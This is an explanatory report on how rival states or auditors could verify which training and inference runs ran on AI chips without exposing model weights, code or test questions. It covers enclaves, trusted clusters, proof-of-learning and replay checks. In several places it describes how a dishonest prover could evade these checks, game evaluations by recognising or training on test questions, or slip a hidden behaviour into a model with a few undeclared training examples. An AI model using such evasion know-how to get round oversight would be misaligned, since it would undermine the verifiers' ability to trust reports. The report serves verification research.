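# Verifying what computation ran on AI chips while keeping model weights and code confidential

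## What a verifier must learn and what must stay secret

Verifying AI computation means checking what work a company or government has run on its AI chips, the specialised processors that developers use to build and operate large AI models. The prover runs the chips and must show that it followed the rules. The verifier checks this without trusting any of the prover's claims. The prover could settle most of the verifier's questions by opening its files, but it will not open them to a competitor or a hostile state because they contain its models, its code and sometimes its military secrets.

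Suppose two rival states agree that no large AI model may go into wide use until it has passed tests of how much it would help someone obtain a weapon of mass destruction. Each state must check the other, so each is both prover and verifier. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) discuss a rule of this kind in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research institute RAND. They argue for verification because a state that restrains itself alone can see its AI industry fall behind while it remains exposed to accidents and attacks made possible by the other side's untested models.

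The easiest check would be to query the other state's public chatbots, but Baker and colleagues point out that this reveals nothing about models in non-public use, such as those running cyberattacks, and that a dishonest prover might recognise the tester's queries. If a model gives dangerous answers, an outside tester also cannot tell whether its safeguards were weak from the start or whether someone later trained them away.

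### Models, computation and commitments

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and code that combines them with an input. Training sets the weights. A program feeds the model data, measures the error in its output, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats this many times. Developers save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, so that they can resume after a fault. Inference is the use of the trained model, in which the chips combine a user's prompt with the weights to produce an answer. A workload is any job on the chips, whether training or inference.

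Engineers measure the size of a workload in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of them a single sum or multiplication. For ordinary language models a rule of thumb gives the computation needed for training as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 500 billion weights and 12 trillion tokens of text would need about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Ten thousand chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would finish the job in about 104 days.

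The RAND paper deals with work of roughly that size. Baker and colleagues define large-scale use as an amount of computation that would occupy thousands of high-end AI chips for several months, and they expect the exact threshold to change as chips improve. A lower threshold would intrude on small computing clusters and even consumer hardware. It would also make verification harder, because many of the methods rely on random samples and cannot distinguish a small violation from noise. A verifier might therefore be able to confirm that 90 percent of a model's training data obeyed a rule, but not that all of it did. Baker and colleagues concede that a powerful model may be dangerous even when few chips run it.

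One further tool comes from cryptography. A cryptographic commitment is a short fingerprint of a file that fixes its contents without revealing them. The prover puts the file through a public mathematical function that turns an input of any length into a string of fixed length, often 256 bits. Changing one digit of the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to work back from the string to the file or to find a second file that fits. (The prover first adds a secret random number, so that an outsider cannot guess the contents and test the guess.)

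Under the testing agreement, the prover would give the verifier fingerprints of its checkpoints and training data at the time of the run. When the verifier later examines those files in a protected setting, it recomputes the fingerprints and compares them with the originals. A match shows that the prover has not altered the files since committing to them, but not that the files were genuine to begin with.

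### Facts to verify and secrets to protect

Most of what a verifier wants to know is simple to state. The table sets each fact beside the material that would establish it.

| What the verifier may want to know | What would help to settle it | Who would gain from a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the chips were training a model or running inference | The code, and records of data passing between chips | Rival developers, who could copy the methods |
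| How much computation a run took | The model's design, the size of its training data, records of chip use | Rival developers, and foreign analysts estimating national capacity |
| Which model produced a given output | The weights, the user's prompt and the answer | Anyone who wants the model without paying to train it, and anyone spying on its users |
| How the model scored on the tests | The weights and the test questions | Thieves of the model, and a prover who wants to prepare for the questions |
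| Whether a model served military purposes | Training data, prompts and outputs from military users | Opposing armed forces |

Model weights and training methods are the most valuable items, because whoever holds them benefits directly. Baker and colleagues contrast them with facts about who owns which data centres, which help a competitor much less. An enemy could use a list of sites to choose military targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite that risk. Leaked prompts would instead harm users who had no part in the agreement.

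*AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes the same fears from the political side: states worry that rivals will find weaknesses in their industrial or military systems, and companies worry about losing the ideas that keep them ahead. The verifier also has to keep its tests secret. A test of a model's knowledge of biological weapons may itself contain dangerous information, and a prover who has seen the questions in advance can train a model to pass, which defeats the test's purpose.

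The problem is tractable because the answers are so much smaller than the evidence. "Pass" or "fail" is one bit, while the weights of the 500-billion-weight model fill about a terabyte at two bytes each. Designers therefore look for ways to run the test on the evidence and release only the answer. They may use confidential computing (hardware that runs an agreed program on encrypted data) or a trusted cluster, a small group of computers that both sides secure. Harack notes that programs have an advantage over the human inspectors of nuclear arms control. Both sides can read a program in full before it runs and confirm that it keeps and transmits nothing beyond what the job requires, whereas nobody can check an inspector's memory this way.

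### Four claims, and the weakest of them

The prover first makes a confidential declaration of which workloads ran and which models, data and code they used. Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's task into four subgoals. For the agreement on testing, these are as follows.

- 1.A: declared uses are reported accurately. The prover states that a certain training run produced its new model and that this model now answers users. The verifier checks that the run took place as described and that the answers come from that model.
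- 1.B: declared uses have the required properties. Knowing that it has the right model, the verifier checks that the model passes the tests. A prover can be entirely honest and still fail here, by openly declaring a deployment that never received approval.
- 2.A: known data centres did no undeclared work. The verifier checks that the declared chips did not also train or serve another large model that nobody tested.
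- 2.B: no hidden data centres exist. The verifier checks that the prover has no other large collection of chips on which an untested model could run.

If all four claims are true, the prover cannot have broken the rule on a large scale. Every large use of chips is either declared, undeclared at a known site, or undeclared at an unknown site.

In practice the verifier will hold each claim with less than full certainty, and the four do not average out. A prover who means to cheat has to get past only one of them and will choose the one where detection is least likely. Writing p for the chance of detecting a violation at each subgoal, the chance for the whole arrangement is approximately

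P ≈ min(p₁A, p₁B, p₂A, p₂B)

If the verifier has a 90 percent chance of detecting a violation at each of three subgoals but only 20 percent at the fourth, its chance of catching a deliberate violation is about 20 percent, because the prover can choose the fourth. Raising the chances at the other three would not help. Baker and colleagues call this an approximation. Cost or inconvenience might push a prover towards a route where detection is more likely, and small violations at several subgoals could add up to a large one. To guard against such accumulation, they suggest a margin, such as setting the threshold at each subgoal to half the threshold for the whole agreement.

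The bound matters most for 2.B, because even complete evidence about known data centres doesn't cover sites the verifier doesn't know about. Verifiers would have to look for those by tracking chips from factory to destruction, inspecting sites, studying satellite images and gathering intelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal built around a coalition led by the United States and China, also relies on tracking chips to verify its limits on training FLOP. The sections below cover 1.A, 1.B and 2.A, which all concern what known chips did. These have some value even without 2.B. For example, a developer who only wants to show how it trained a particular model doesn't need to prove that it has no secret data centre.

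For evidence, Baker and colleagues identify six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four subgoals:

1. security features built into AI chips
2. network taps, which record data passing between chips or servers
3. analog sensors, such as power meters
4. whistleblower programmes
5. interviews with staff
6. national intelligence activities

Adding layers helps if they cover the same subgoal. If two independent layers each detect a violation half the time, together they detect it three quarters of the time, because it goes undetected only when both miss it. The three layers that rely on people could start with little preparation, but their success depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal those people are. The technical layers need more research before a verifier could rely on them against a determined state.

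### Why ordinary audits fall short

A financial auditor checks a client's books by writing to the client's bank, which has its own records and usually no reason to lie. Domestic audits of AI developers can work similarly, with courts and regulators backing the auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a scale of AI Assurance Levels to standardise what auditors can and cannot conclude from different audits, and recommends the first level as a baseline for frontier AI.

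Rival states may have no neutral third party like the bank. The chip designer could vouch for the prover through attestation, a signed statement from a chip about the software it is running. The cloud provider could supply its usage logs, and the user could supply records of the run. But all three may be companies in the prover's own country, under the orders of its government. If they side with the prover, their records add no independent evidence, even if they match.

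Baker and colleagues count untrusted designers and manufacturers among the main obstacles to relying on a chip's own security features, especially between the United States and China. The prover also worries that any device the verifier brings in could contain hidden functions for espionage or sabotage. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, hosted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a design that tries to avoid the need for chips both sides trust by controlling how information moves.

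Divided responsibility also makes it hard to assign blame. If a violation occurs on rented chips, the user may have acted alone, or the cloud provider or host government may have known about it. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud providers and host governments to report violations. Both can reasonably expect to notice a violation before a foreign verifier does, so their silence would count as a sign of complicity.

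### Political interest in late 2026

Washington and Beijing have begun to talk about AI risks, but they have announced nothing that would require verifying what ran on AI chips. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and hold a dialogue in November, as Wu reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The article mentions no way to confirm that either side keeps this promise, which covers the uses of AI that armed forces guard most closely. Trump also spoke against global regulation of AI at the summit, and China's official account of the meeting included no specific safety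 mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

Researchers have gone further than the two governments. Five days after the leaders met, the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by twelve Chinese and Western authors on how the two countries might verify each other's commitments. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that verification could help the two countries cooperate on a wider range of cross-border risks, because each would have more reason to believe that the other was keeping its word. They examine how to turn broad aims into concrete claims that someone can check, and they discuss approaches based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. They do not present these approaches as ready for use. The mechanisms vary in maturity, and finding arrangements that both sides accept will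 take more research, more testing, and work with public authorities and industry.

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies also asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that Washington use its dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures. On the Chinese side, Dong writes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article published by Tsinghua University, that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. That is true of some computations, but for the months-long workloads in the RAND paper, Baker and colleagues expect the technical layers to remain possible to circumvent until research and infrastructure advance substantially.

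## Examining secret models and code without copying them

To carry out the testing agreement, the verifier must test a secret model with secret questions, on a computer that prevents either side from copying the other's files. Confidential computing aims to provide this protection inside a chip, using encryption. A trusted cluster provides it with ordinary machines, locked rooms and guards.

### How confidential computing works

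Normally, whoever controls a computer can read whatever it is processing. Encryption protects files on a disk or a network, but most processors work on unencrypted data in memory. A chip with confidential computing encrypts the memory too, using a temporary key that even the owner's software cannot read. Engineers call the protected area a secure enclave or trusted execution environment.

Encryption doesn't protect the weights if the program inside the enclave sends them to someone, so both sides need to know what is running. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software (the firmware and operating system). Attestation gives outsiders evidence of what started. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate confirming that the key is genuine. As the machine starts, each layer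 of software records a fingerprint of the next before running it, and the chip signs the list of fingerprints with its key.

Suppose the verifier has 1,000 secret questions about biological weapons, and the agreement lets a model give dangerous help on at most ten. A test could run as follows.

1. Both sides inspect a program that loads a model, asks the questions, grades the answers and prints one word. Each side records the program's fingerprint.
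2. A machine starts the program and issues an attestation. This includes a random number that each side has just supplied, so nobody can pass off an old report as new.
3. Each side checks the manufacturer's certificate, the random number and the fingerprints. If anything is wrong, it sends nothing.
4. The prover encrypts its weights so that only this enclave can read them, and the verifier does the same with its questions.
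5. The program compares the weights with the prover's earlier cryptographic commitment, then asks the questions and counts the dangerous answers.
6. It releases "pass" or "fail" with a signature linking the result to the agreed program. The enclave shuts down and destroys its memory key.

Even if the commitment matches, users might receive a different model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests checking that the code and weights run in the enclave during the test match those used in training or deployment.

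A fingerprint is useful only if people know which software it belongs to. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes that developers publish the system software's source code in a form anyone can rebuild into an identical file. The lowest layers of a processor's firmware are closed-source, so users have to trust the manufacturer for those.

The code that runs a frontier model may itself be a trade secret, which makes step 1 difficult. The same paper offers a partial solution. The developer hides the sensitive parts of its code, and the enclave guarantees that those parts call only functions from an agreed list. These functions perform simple operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers, and cannot send data out. The verifier does not learn how the developer combined them.

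### Why the answer should be short

A *k*-bit result can take only 2ᵏ values, so a whole-number score from 0 to 100 needs seven bits. A verifier that ran one pass-or-fail test every day for ten years would receive one bit per test, or 3,650 bits in total. That is less than half a kilobyte, even if the verifier had designed every test to extract the terabyte of weights in the earlier example.

This is why a prover can accept questions it is not allowed to read. Baker and colleagues add a second protection. The agreed program can let the verifier's test run the model while blocking its access to individual weights.

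Even a one-bit answer can reveal whether a model was trained on a certain military dataset, so the parties must agree on what a test may check as well as how much it may output. Information can also leak outside the official output, for example through the timing of messages between chips.

One bit gives a verifier very little information about why a model failed. Human auditors could design new tests as they went along, but they would need to see intermediate results. Baker and colleagues suggest capping the number of bits the auditors receive, or physically isolating auditors who volunteer for the work. AI agents could do the same job and have their memory wiped afterwards, although it is unclear when they will be reliable enough.

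### From a toy model to a commercial one

The UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, tried the method in 2024 with the AI developer Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that makes privacy software. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the pilot. GPT-2, a small public model, stood in for Anthropic's secret models, and five rows from a public biology dataset for the institute's secret questions. The test ran on an NVIDIA H100, an AI chip with confidential computing, alongside an AMD processor in Microsoft's cloud. OpenMined's PySyft software handled the submission and approval of code.

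Preparing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the files, computing and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds, about 4 percent of the total. People spent nearly all the rest agreeing on what to run. The pilot showed that two organisations could complete the procedure together, but it barely tested the procedure's security. The researcher could see the model's full design, and OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that neither organisation had actual confidential material at stake.

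*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a test, announced by Google DeepMind in August 2026, in which evaluators could not see the weights of a Gemini model and Google could not see the evaluators' prompts. The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, ran on an H100 in Google's cloud. AVERI, an American institute for AI auditing, used prompts that the benchmark group MLCommons had never shown to any model. These prompts covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own private prompts about harmful content.

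The evaluators still had to trust Google in several ways. Trask and colleagues report that removing Google's proprietary code from the test would have taken too much engineering, so nobody could inspect all the code or restrict it to the agreed list. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Google also ran the cloud, and its services signed and verified the attestation report. AVERI's staff read and graded the model's answers themselves, which meant that far more than one bit left the enclave. These arrangements may suit a company and an auditor that cooperate, but a hostile state would have reason to object to each of them.

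### What current chips offer

Speed is no longer much of an obstacle to confidential computing. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the speed of a server with eight NVIDIA B200 chips with confidential computing on and off. The protection covered the main processor, the AI chips and the links between them. It slowed well-configured inference by about 1 to 3 percent and training on all eight chips by 10 to 13 percent. Poor configurations lost 30 to 40 percent of their speed. Almost all the slowdown came from encrypting communication, and calculation itself ran at nearly full speed.

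Each B200 has 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so eight of them can hold the one-terabyte model from the earlier example. Larger models, and training runs across thousands of chips, need protection that spans many servers, which Asad and Grunseid did not measure. They also assumed the chips were secure and tested only how much the protection slows computation.

Baker and colleagues list Huawei, Graphcore, Google and NVIDIA as chip designers that have built or announced versions of confidential computing. Commercial demand is helping to advance the technology. Gloria Z (2026) points out in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that Apple, WhatsApp and Google already use enclaves to show customers that the companies cannot read their data. A treaty verifier could build on the same attestation checks, but it would face a far more powerful adversary than a customer worried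 about privacy does.

### A signed certificate for every workload

A test in an enclave covers one model on one occasion. Baker and colleagues propose using the same hardware features to record everything a prover's chips do. Secure boot would keep special system software on the chips permanently, and this software would sign a certificate for each workload. A certificate might state that a model came from particular code and data, or that a certain model produced a piece of text from a given prompt.

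When the prover loads a job, it labels the job as training or inference and states where the weights, training data and user data will be in memory. The system software can check this label against the code and the data moving through the chips, or it can sign a log to be examined later in an enclave or trusted cluster. In a job labeled as training, for instance, the chips should repeatedly combine their updates to the weights, and the main output should be the finished weights.

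An authentic certificate can still mislabel a computation. The signature proves that a genuine chip produced the record and that nobody has altered it since. The accuracy of a label such as "inference" depends on how well the software can interpret the prover's code, which a dishonest prover may obscure. Baker and colleagues list reliably identifying models and data, despite attempts to disguise them, among the unsolved research problems.

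The verifier must also check that the prover has not withheld any certificates. Each chip could count its certificates with a counter that only goes up. If the counter stands at 412 and the prover hands over 411 certificates, one is missing. Alternatively, the certificates could state how many chip-hours each job used. Ten thousand chips running for 30 days provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If the certificates add up to 7 million, the missing 200,000 equal about 280 chips running for the full 30 days. This simple form of compute accounting requires the verifier to know how many chips there are and how long they ran.

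### Reasons to doubt the hardware

Research from 2025 and 2026 does not yet justify relying on confidential computing when the machine's owner is the adversary. Trask and colleagues give the usual argument for enclaves, that a cloud provider and a chip manufacturer would have to collude to break the guarantee. Customers can reasonably assume they won't, but a government may be able to give orders to both companies, so the argument is weakest between rival states.

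The security record is also poor. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and related security features. Individual researchers with small budgets have broken the protections of leading companies. Some products, including the iPhone, have become more secure. But chip companies rarely invite leading outside laboratories to attack their designs, and they have commercial reasons to put speed ahead of security.

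The verifier may also distrust the chip's supplier. Gloria Z considers the difficulty of auditing hardware the biggest problem for enclaves in this setting. Inspectors could take apart a random sample of chips and scan them layer by layer, but a modern chip can have up to 100 layers. They would have to establish both that the design was trustworthy and that the factory had followed it.

The prover also controls the building that houses the chips, so its staff can handle them. Cameras that reveal tampering would help. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes existing attestation features as a patchwork. It proposes extending them across an entire data centre, with cameras that third parties can check.

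Finally, software updates can fix some flaws in firmware but usually cannot repair the silicon. Baker and colleagues work out what replacement might cost:

4,000,000 chips × $30,000 per chip = $120 billion

The number of chips comes from an estimate of NVIDIA's shipments to data centres in 2023 alone, so replacing every affected chip in use today could cost much more.

### Trusted clusters

In a trusted cluster, the examination runs on separate machines, so it does not depend on the prover's chips. In the version Baker and colleagues describe, the verifier supplies, physically secures and operates the computers. The prover supervises the work and controls everything that leaves. It can surround the room with a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, check the cables, and search departing staff for storage devices.

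Under this division, the verifier chooses the machines and can buy them from suppliers it trusts, because it has most reason to fear a false result. The prover, whose main concern is theft, guards the exits and can confirm that only the agreed answer leaves. If the prover knows roughly what the output should look like, it can also check the content. Someone could still bribe a guard, but Baker and colleagues note that the prover already runs this risk in its own data centres.

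The prover's code may need the prover's own type of chip, which would make the verifier rely again on hardware from an untrusted supplier. The verifier could ask for a version of the code that runs on the verifier's hardware and compare the results. It could also emulate the prover's chip in software, but this takes around 10,000 times as much computation and is practical only for very small jobs.

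Secret files do not have to stay in the cluster permanently. In the system MIRI describes, the prover stores the evidence and the verifier holds only cryptographic commitments to it. The verifier can later choose a random part of the evidence, which the prover must bring into the secure environment.

Harack, Trager and colleagues make a jointly verified data centre central to their proposals in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They combine it with simple verification devices installed in the data centres that do the ordinary work. They assume that intelligence agencies and armed forces will use AI for secret purposes and that a treaty may have to cover those uses. Even so, they expect that five years of serious effort would make rules on data-centre computation verifiable, though they judge that states could not verify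 such rules today.

### Would a state let its code in?

Scher and Thiergart raise a political objection to any method that needs access to code, even a secure one. If governments come to depend on advanced AI, its code and weights could be among their most sensitive secrets, comparable to the location of nuclear weapons. A state might then refuse to bring them into a shared facility.

The code enters the facility but only a concise answer leaves, as Scher and Thiergart also argue. The verifier learns whether a declaration was correct, but nothing about how the model works. This limits what the verifier is supposed to learn, but the state must still believe that the facility will not leak. Scher and Thiergart accept that this could require new AI hardware or very strict security. A leak would also be permanent, because a state cannot take back a copied model the way it can move a missile whose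 position an enemy has discovered. Releasing only short answers therefore makes access easier to accept, but a state may still refuse.

### Comparing the two options

| | Confidential computing on the prover's chips | Trusted cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Trust required | The chip's designer and manufacturer, and the chip's resistance to its owner | For the verifier, its own machines and staff; for the prover, its control of the exits |
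| Cost | A few percent of speed for inference and more for training; perhaps $120 billion or more if flaws force replacement | A small set of machines, a secured building and staff on both sides |
| Readiness | In use between cooperating companies and institutes; doubtful between rival states | Much of the technology exists, but Baker and colleagues list building such clusters as an open task |

Confidential computing is the easier choice for a company dealing with an auditor, because the chips are already on sale and both sides may be willing to trust the supplier. Rival states have better reason to choose a trusted cluster, because they would need to secure only a small number of machines and could start before anyone redesigns the main AI chips.

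RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a facility with strictly separated systems and one-way data links, and concludes that developers could build one today with proven technologies. The design is meant for running models in settings such as national security and emergency response, but a trusted cluster would also have to satisfy two parties that each suspect the other of sabotage.

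The cluster can examine only the files that the prover brings to it, so it reveals less than certificates from the prover's own chips would. A model may match its commitment and pass every test even if the prover's account of how it trained the model is false.

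## Checking that a declared training or inference run took place

A verifier can check a declared training run by repeating part of it and comparing the result with the declared one. This method, called re-execution, requires the prover's checkpoints, data and code, so it has to happen in a trusted cluster or under confidential computing.

A matching result does not by itself show that the declared run took place. Baker and colleagues call a declaration faithful if running the declared workload produces the claimed result, and unique if nobody could in practice have produced a faithful declaration without running that workload. Suppose the prover declares that it trained a model on novels and encyclopaedias. The declaration is faithful if training on those books produces the model's weights. It is not unique if the prover could have trained the model on something else and then devised a declaration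 about books that leads to the same weights. Re-execution tests faithfulness, but uniqueness requires extra rules about how the prover trains and what it records.

### Proof of learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, describe a record of checkpoints and data meant to show that someone did the computation of a training run. During training, the prover:

1. saves a checkpoint every *k* steps, where one step is one adjustment of the weights
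2. notes which training examples it used at each step, with a fingerprint of those examples
3. notes the settings, such as how far each step may move the weights.

The verifier then:

4. tests whether the starting weights look random in the way the prover claims, or asks for a separate proof if training began from an existing model
5. measures how far the weights moved between neighbouring checkpoints, and selects the largest moves in each pass through the data
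6. loads the checkpoint before each selected move and repeats the *k* steps with the recorded data and settings
7. accepts the segment if its own result, W′, is close enough to the prover's next checkpoint, W:

d(W′, W) ≤ δ

The distance *d* can be the ordinary straight-line distance, with each weight as one coordinate. The tolerance δ has to be larger than the differences between repeats of an honest run, and much smaller than the distance between two independently trained models.

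Jia and colleagues repeated the training of small image classifiers and measured how far the new weights were from the originals. On a scale where 1 is the distance between two independently trained models, repeating one training step of ResNet-20 gave a distance of 0.001. Repeating all 78,000 steps gave 0.955, even with the same starting weights and data order. A verifier that re-ran the whole job would therefore learn very little from comparing the final weights, so it has to compare short segments.

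Proof-of-learning was designed to settle who owns a model, and it assumes a cheater who wants to use less compute than the original training did. A state hiding a violation might be willing to use more. Researchers later produced false proofs with little compute, and *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) argues that any provable guarantee depends on open problems in learning theory.

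### How many segments to repeat

If the verifier picks segments at random, its chance of finding at least one false segment is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

where *f* is the share of segments that are false and *n* is the number it checks. If 1 percent are false, 300 checks give 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent.

The 500-billion-weight model from the earlier example trained for 104 days on 10,000 chips. If the prover saves 10,000 checkpoints, each segment covers about 15 minutes of training. Repeating 300 segments takes 3 percent of the original computation, or about a month on a trusted cluster with 1,000 of the same chips. With 100,000 checkpoints, repeating 300 segments would take three days, but the saved weights would fill 100 petabytes instead of 10.

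Random checks are much less likely to find a false segment when false segments are rare. If 0.1 percent of segments are false, 300 checks have a 26 percent chance of finding at least one. If only one segment in 10,000 is false, the chance is 3 percent. A single false segment can matter a great deal, because everything after it may build on training that the prover never declared. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend running tests that need little compute on every segment, alongside the more compute-intensive re-runs of a few.

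### Tying the record to the chips and the data

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes having chips record evidence during the run. A chip's built-in software would pause at random moments to store a fingerprint of the weights then in the chip's memory. A large model is split across many chips, so each fingerprint would cover only part of it. The prover would later have to supply a training record that leads to weights with that fingerprint. The two sides would test the record in a trusted cluster. Outside that cluster, the verifier would see only fingerprints.

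Inspectors would visit a random sample of chips to read the stored fingerprints and look for tampering. Shavit calculates that if a prover has 100,000 chips and each takes a snapshot about every ten days, inspectors would need 771 inspections a year for a 90 percent chance of catching a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP within 30 days of its end. A run of 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP would require only 60, because a larger run leaves traces on more chips. The plan works only if the chip's owner can't defeat its security features, or at least can't do so without leaving visible damage. Shavit also knew of no simple way for a chip to tell AI training from other heavy computation, such as climate modelling, and would have exempted some chips until someone found one.

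A snapshot shows that certain weights existed at a certain time, but not which data produced them. For this, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, introduced proof of training data in 2023. Their protocol takes away the prover's freedom to choose the starting weights and the order of the data. The prover computes a seed, a number that determines both, from the dataset itself:

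seed = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₐ), r)

Here H is the fingerprint function, d₁ to dₐ are the training examples, and r is a short number that lets an honest prover run several experiments on the same data. Changing one character in one example changes the seed, which changes the order of all the examples. The prover must therefore fix its dataset before it can know what the model's weights will be when it trains on each example. This makes it very hard to construct a second dataset that leads to the same model.

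The second part of the protocol uses a habit of language models. A model predicts a text unusually well just after training on it, and the advantage then fades. Choi and colleagues measure this memorisation as

M = (average error on text held back from training) − (error on the training example)

If the record is honest, M jumps at the checkpoint after the example's segment. The verifier can test this with 1 percent of the examples in each segment. It only has to run the model, which takes about a third as much compute as training it, and the new tests use about 1.3 percent of the compute of the original training in total. Segments that look suspicious are then re-executed.

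Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, with 124 million weights, on 8.8 billion tokens, and also examined published checkpoints of three Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion weights. The memorisation pattern appeared in all of them and was clearer in larger models, although it weakened towards the end of training. In the GPT-2 experiments, the test could detect segments where training had skipped as little as 5 percent of the declared data.

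Undeclared extra data is harder to find, because the verifier can't test for text it doesn't have. Adding 50 percent more text of the same kind, or 5 percent more of a different kind, did move the weights noticeably further than expected. Smaller additions can go unnoticed, such as some copyrighted books or a few examples that train a hidden behaviour into the model. The largest model tested was also 500 times smaller than the one in the example above.

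Choi and colleagues' protocol lets the verifier see the weights, data and code. They left confidentiality to later work and suggest adding it as Shavit does, with fingerprints and a secure cluster.

The prover's code needs checking too, since repeating a program shows only that it gives the same result twice. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring the code to have the recognisable structure of training:

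Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ + u(g₁, …, gᵢ)

Each *g* is a gradient, the direction of weight change that would alter the error fastest, and *u* is a short rule for turning gradients into an update. The verifier can calculate the gradients with its own code and compare the results. Testing reliably for deceptive code is still an unsolved problem, both here and for workload certificates.

### Models that generate their own training data

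In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. The attempts become the training data. They don't exist when the run begins, so the prover cannot fingerprint them or shuffle them into a random order in advance.

Choi and colleagues offer a partial solution for data that arrives in large batches, where the prover can compute a new seed for each batch. They say their protocol does not apply to reinforcement learning. Baker and colleagues suggest checking how the prover generated the data. Since generation is a form of inference, a verifier could in principle rerun samples of it, but this would add a second process to verify at every stage of the run.

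The gap is becoming more important. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, a June 2026 proposal by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, lists reinforcement learning among the techniques that frontier models increasingly depend on.

### Why honest re-runs differ

Computers round numbers, so the order of addition can change a sum. Suppose a machine keeps three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds to 101. AI chips split long sums among thousands of parallel processes, and the order can depend on which finishes first. Chips and software libraries also vary in how they divide the work. Each training step starts from the result of the last, so the differences build up.

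A verifier can tolerate differences between repeated runs by comparing short segments and allowing a margin, as in proof of learning. A wider margin accepts more honest runs but also makes deliberate changes easier to hide. The alternative is to make the computation exactly repeatable. Jia and colleagues tried the settings that a standard software library offers for this purpose. On ResNet-20, the settings reduced the error from repeating the whole run by about 40 percent, but they slowed training considerably and lowered the model's accuracy by more than one percentage point. ResNet-50, a larger network, showed no similar reduction in error.

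With more recent software, exact repeatability slows training less. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report a slowdown of 1.6 to 8.2 percent for a 7-billion-weight Llama model on eight H100 chips. But very large models often require splitting individual layers across chips, and in that case the repeatable settings reduced communication bandwidth by 64 to 89 percent. The researchers propose writing new software to avoid this loss.

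Baker and colleagues argue that inference results vary for only a few reasons, and they list six, each with a fairly simple remedy. Without these remedies, a verifier might be unable to replay a commercial system exactly, because the result could depend on every layer of the prover's software and hardware.

- Chatbots choose words partly at random, so the prover records the seeds of its random numbers.
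- Some models, called mixtures of experts, send each prompt through only some of their parts, and the choice can depend on which other prompts arrive together. The verifier replays the whole group.
- Rounding makes the order of addition matter. Whole numbers avoid this, and many developers already convert weights to whole numbers to save computing power.
- Machines may handle numbers that grow too large in different ways, so both sides agree on one way.
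- Divisions still need rounding, and both sides use the same procedure.
- Hardware faults occasionally change a result, but they are so rare that the verifier can simply repeat the calculation.

This is a convincing case that inference can be replayed exactly, though the prover would have to run its service in the agreed way from the start. The case is weaker for training. Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini model on fully deterministic infrastructure, but it used Google's own chips, and a verifier with different hardware would have a harder task.

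### Checking which model answered

A verifier can re-run a random sample of prompts on the declared model and compare the answers. This requires the prover to keep users' prompts. Baker and colleagues estimate that storage would add at most about 0.01 percent to the cost of inference, so the main difficulty is privacy. The prover could delete prompts after a few days, or large customers could keep their own logs. The verifier could also choose the sample from a list of fingerprints, so the prover would store only the selected prompts.

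*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTune, a system that checks both inference and fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. It is meant for customers who pay a company to fine-tune and run a model whose weights they aren't allowed to see. The company divides the computation into blocks, each covering a few of the model's layers and a few training steps. It stores the numbers that enter and leave each block and sends the customer fingerprints of those numbers. Afterwards the customer picks blocks at random, and a secure enclave recomputes them. The enclave only needs to hold a few layers at a time, so it can check models too large to fit in its memory.

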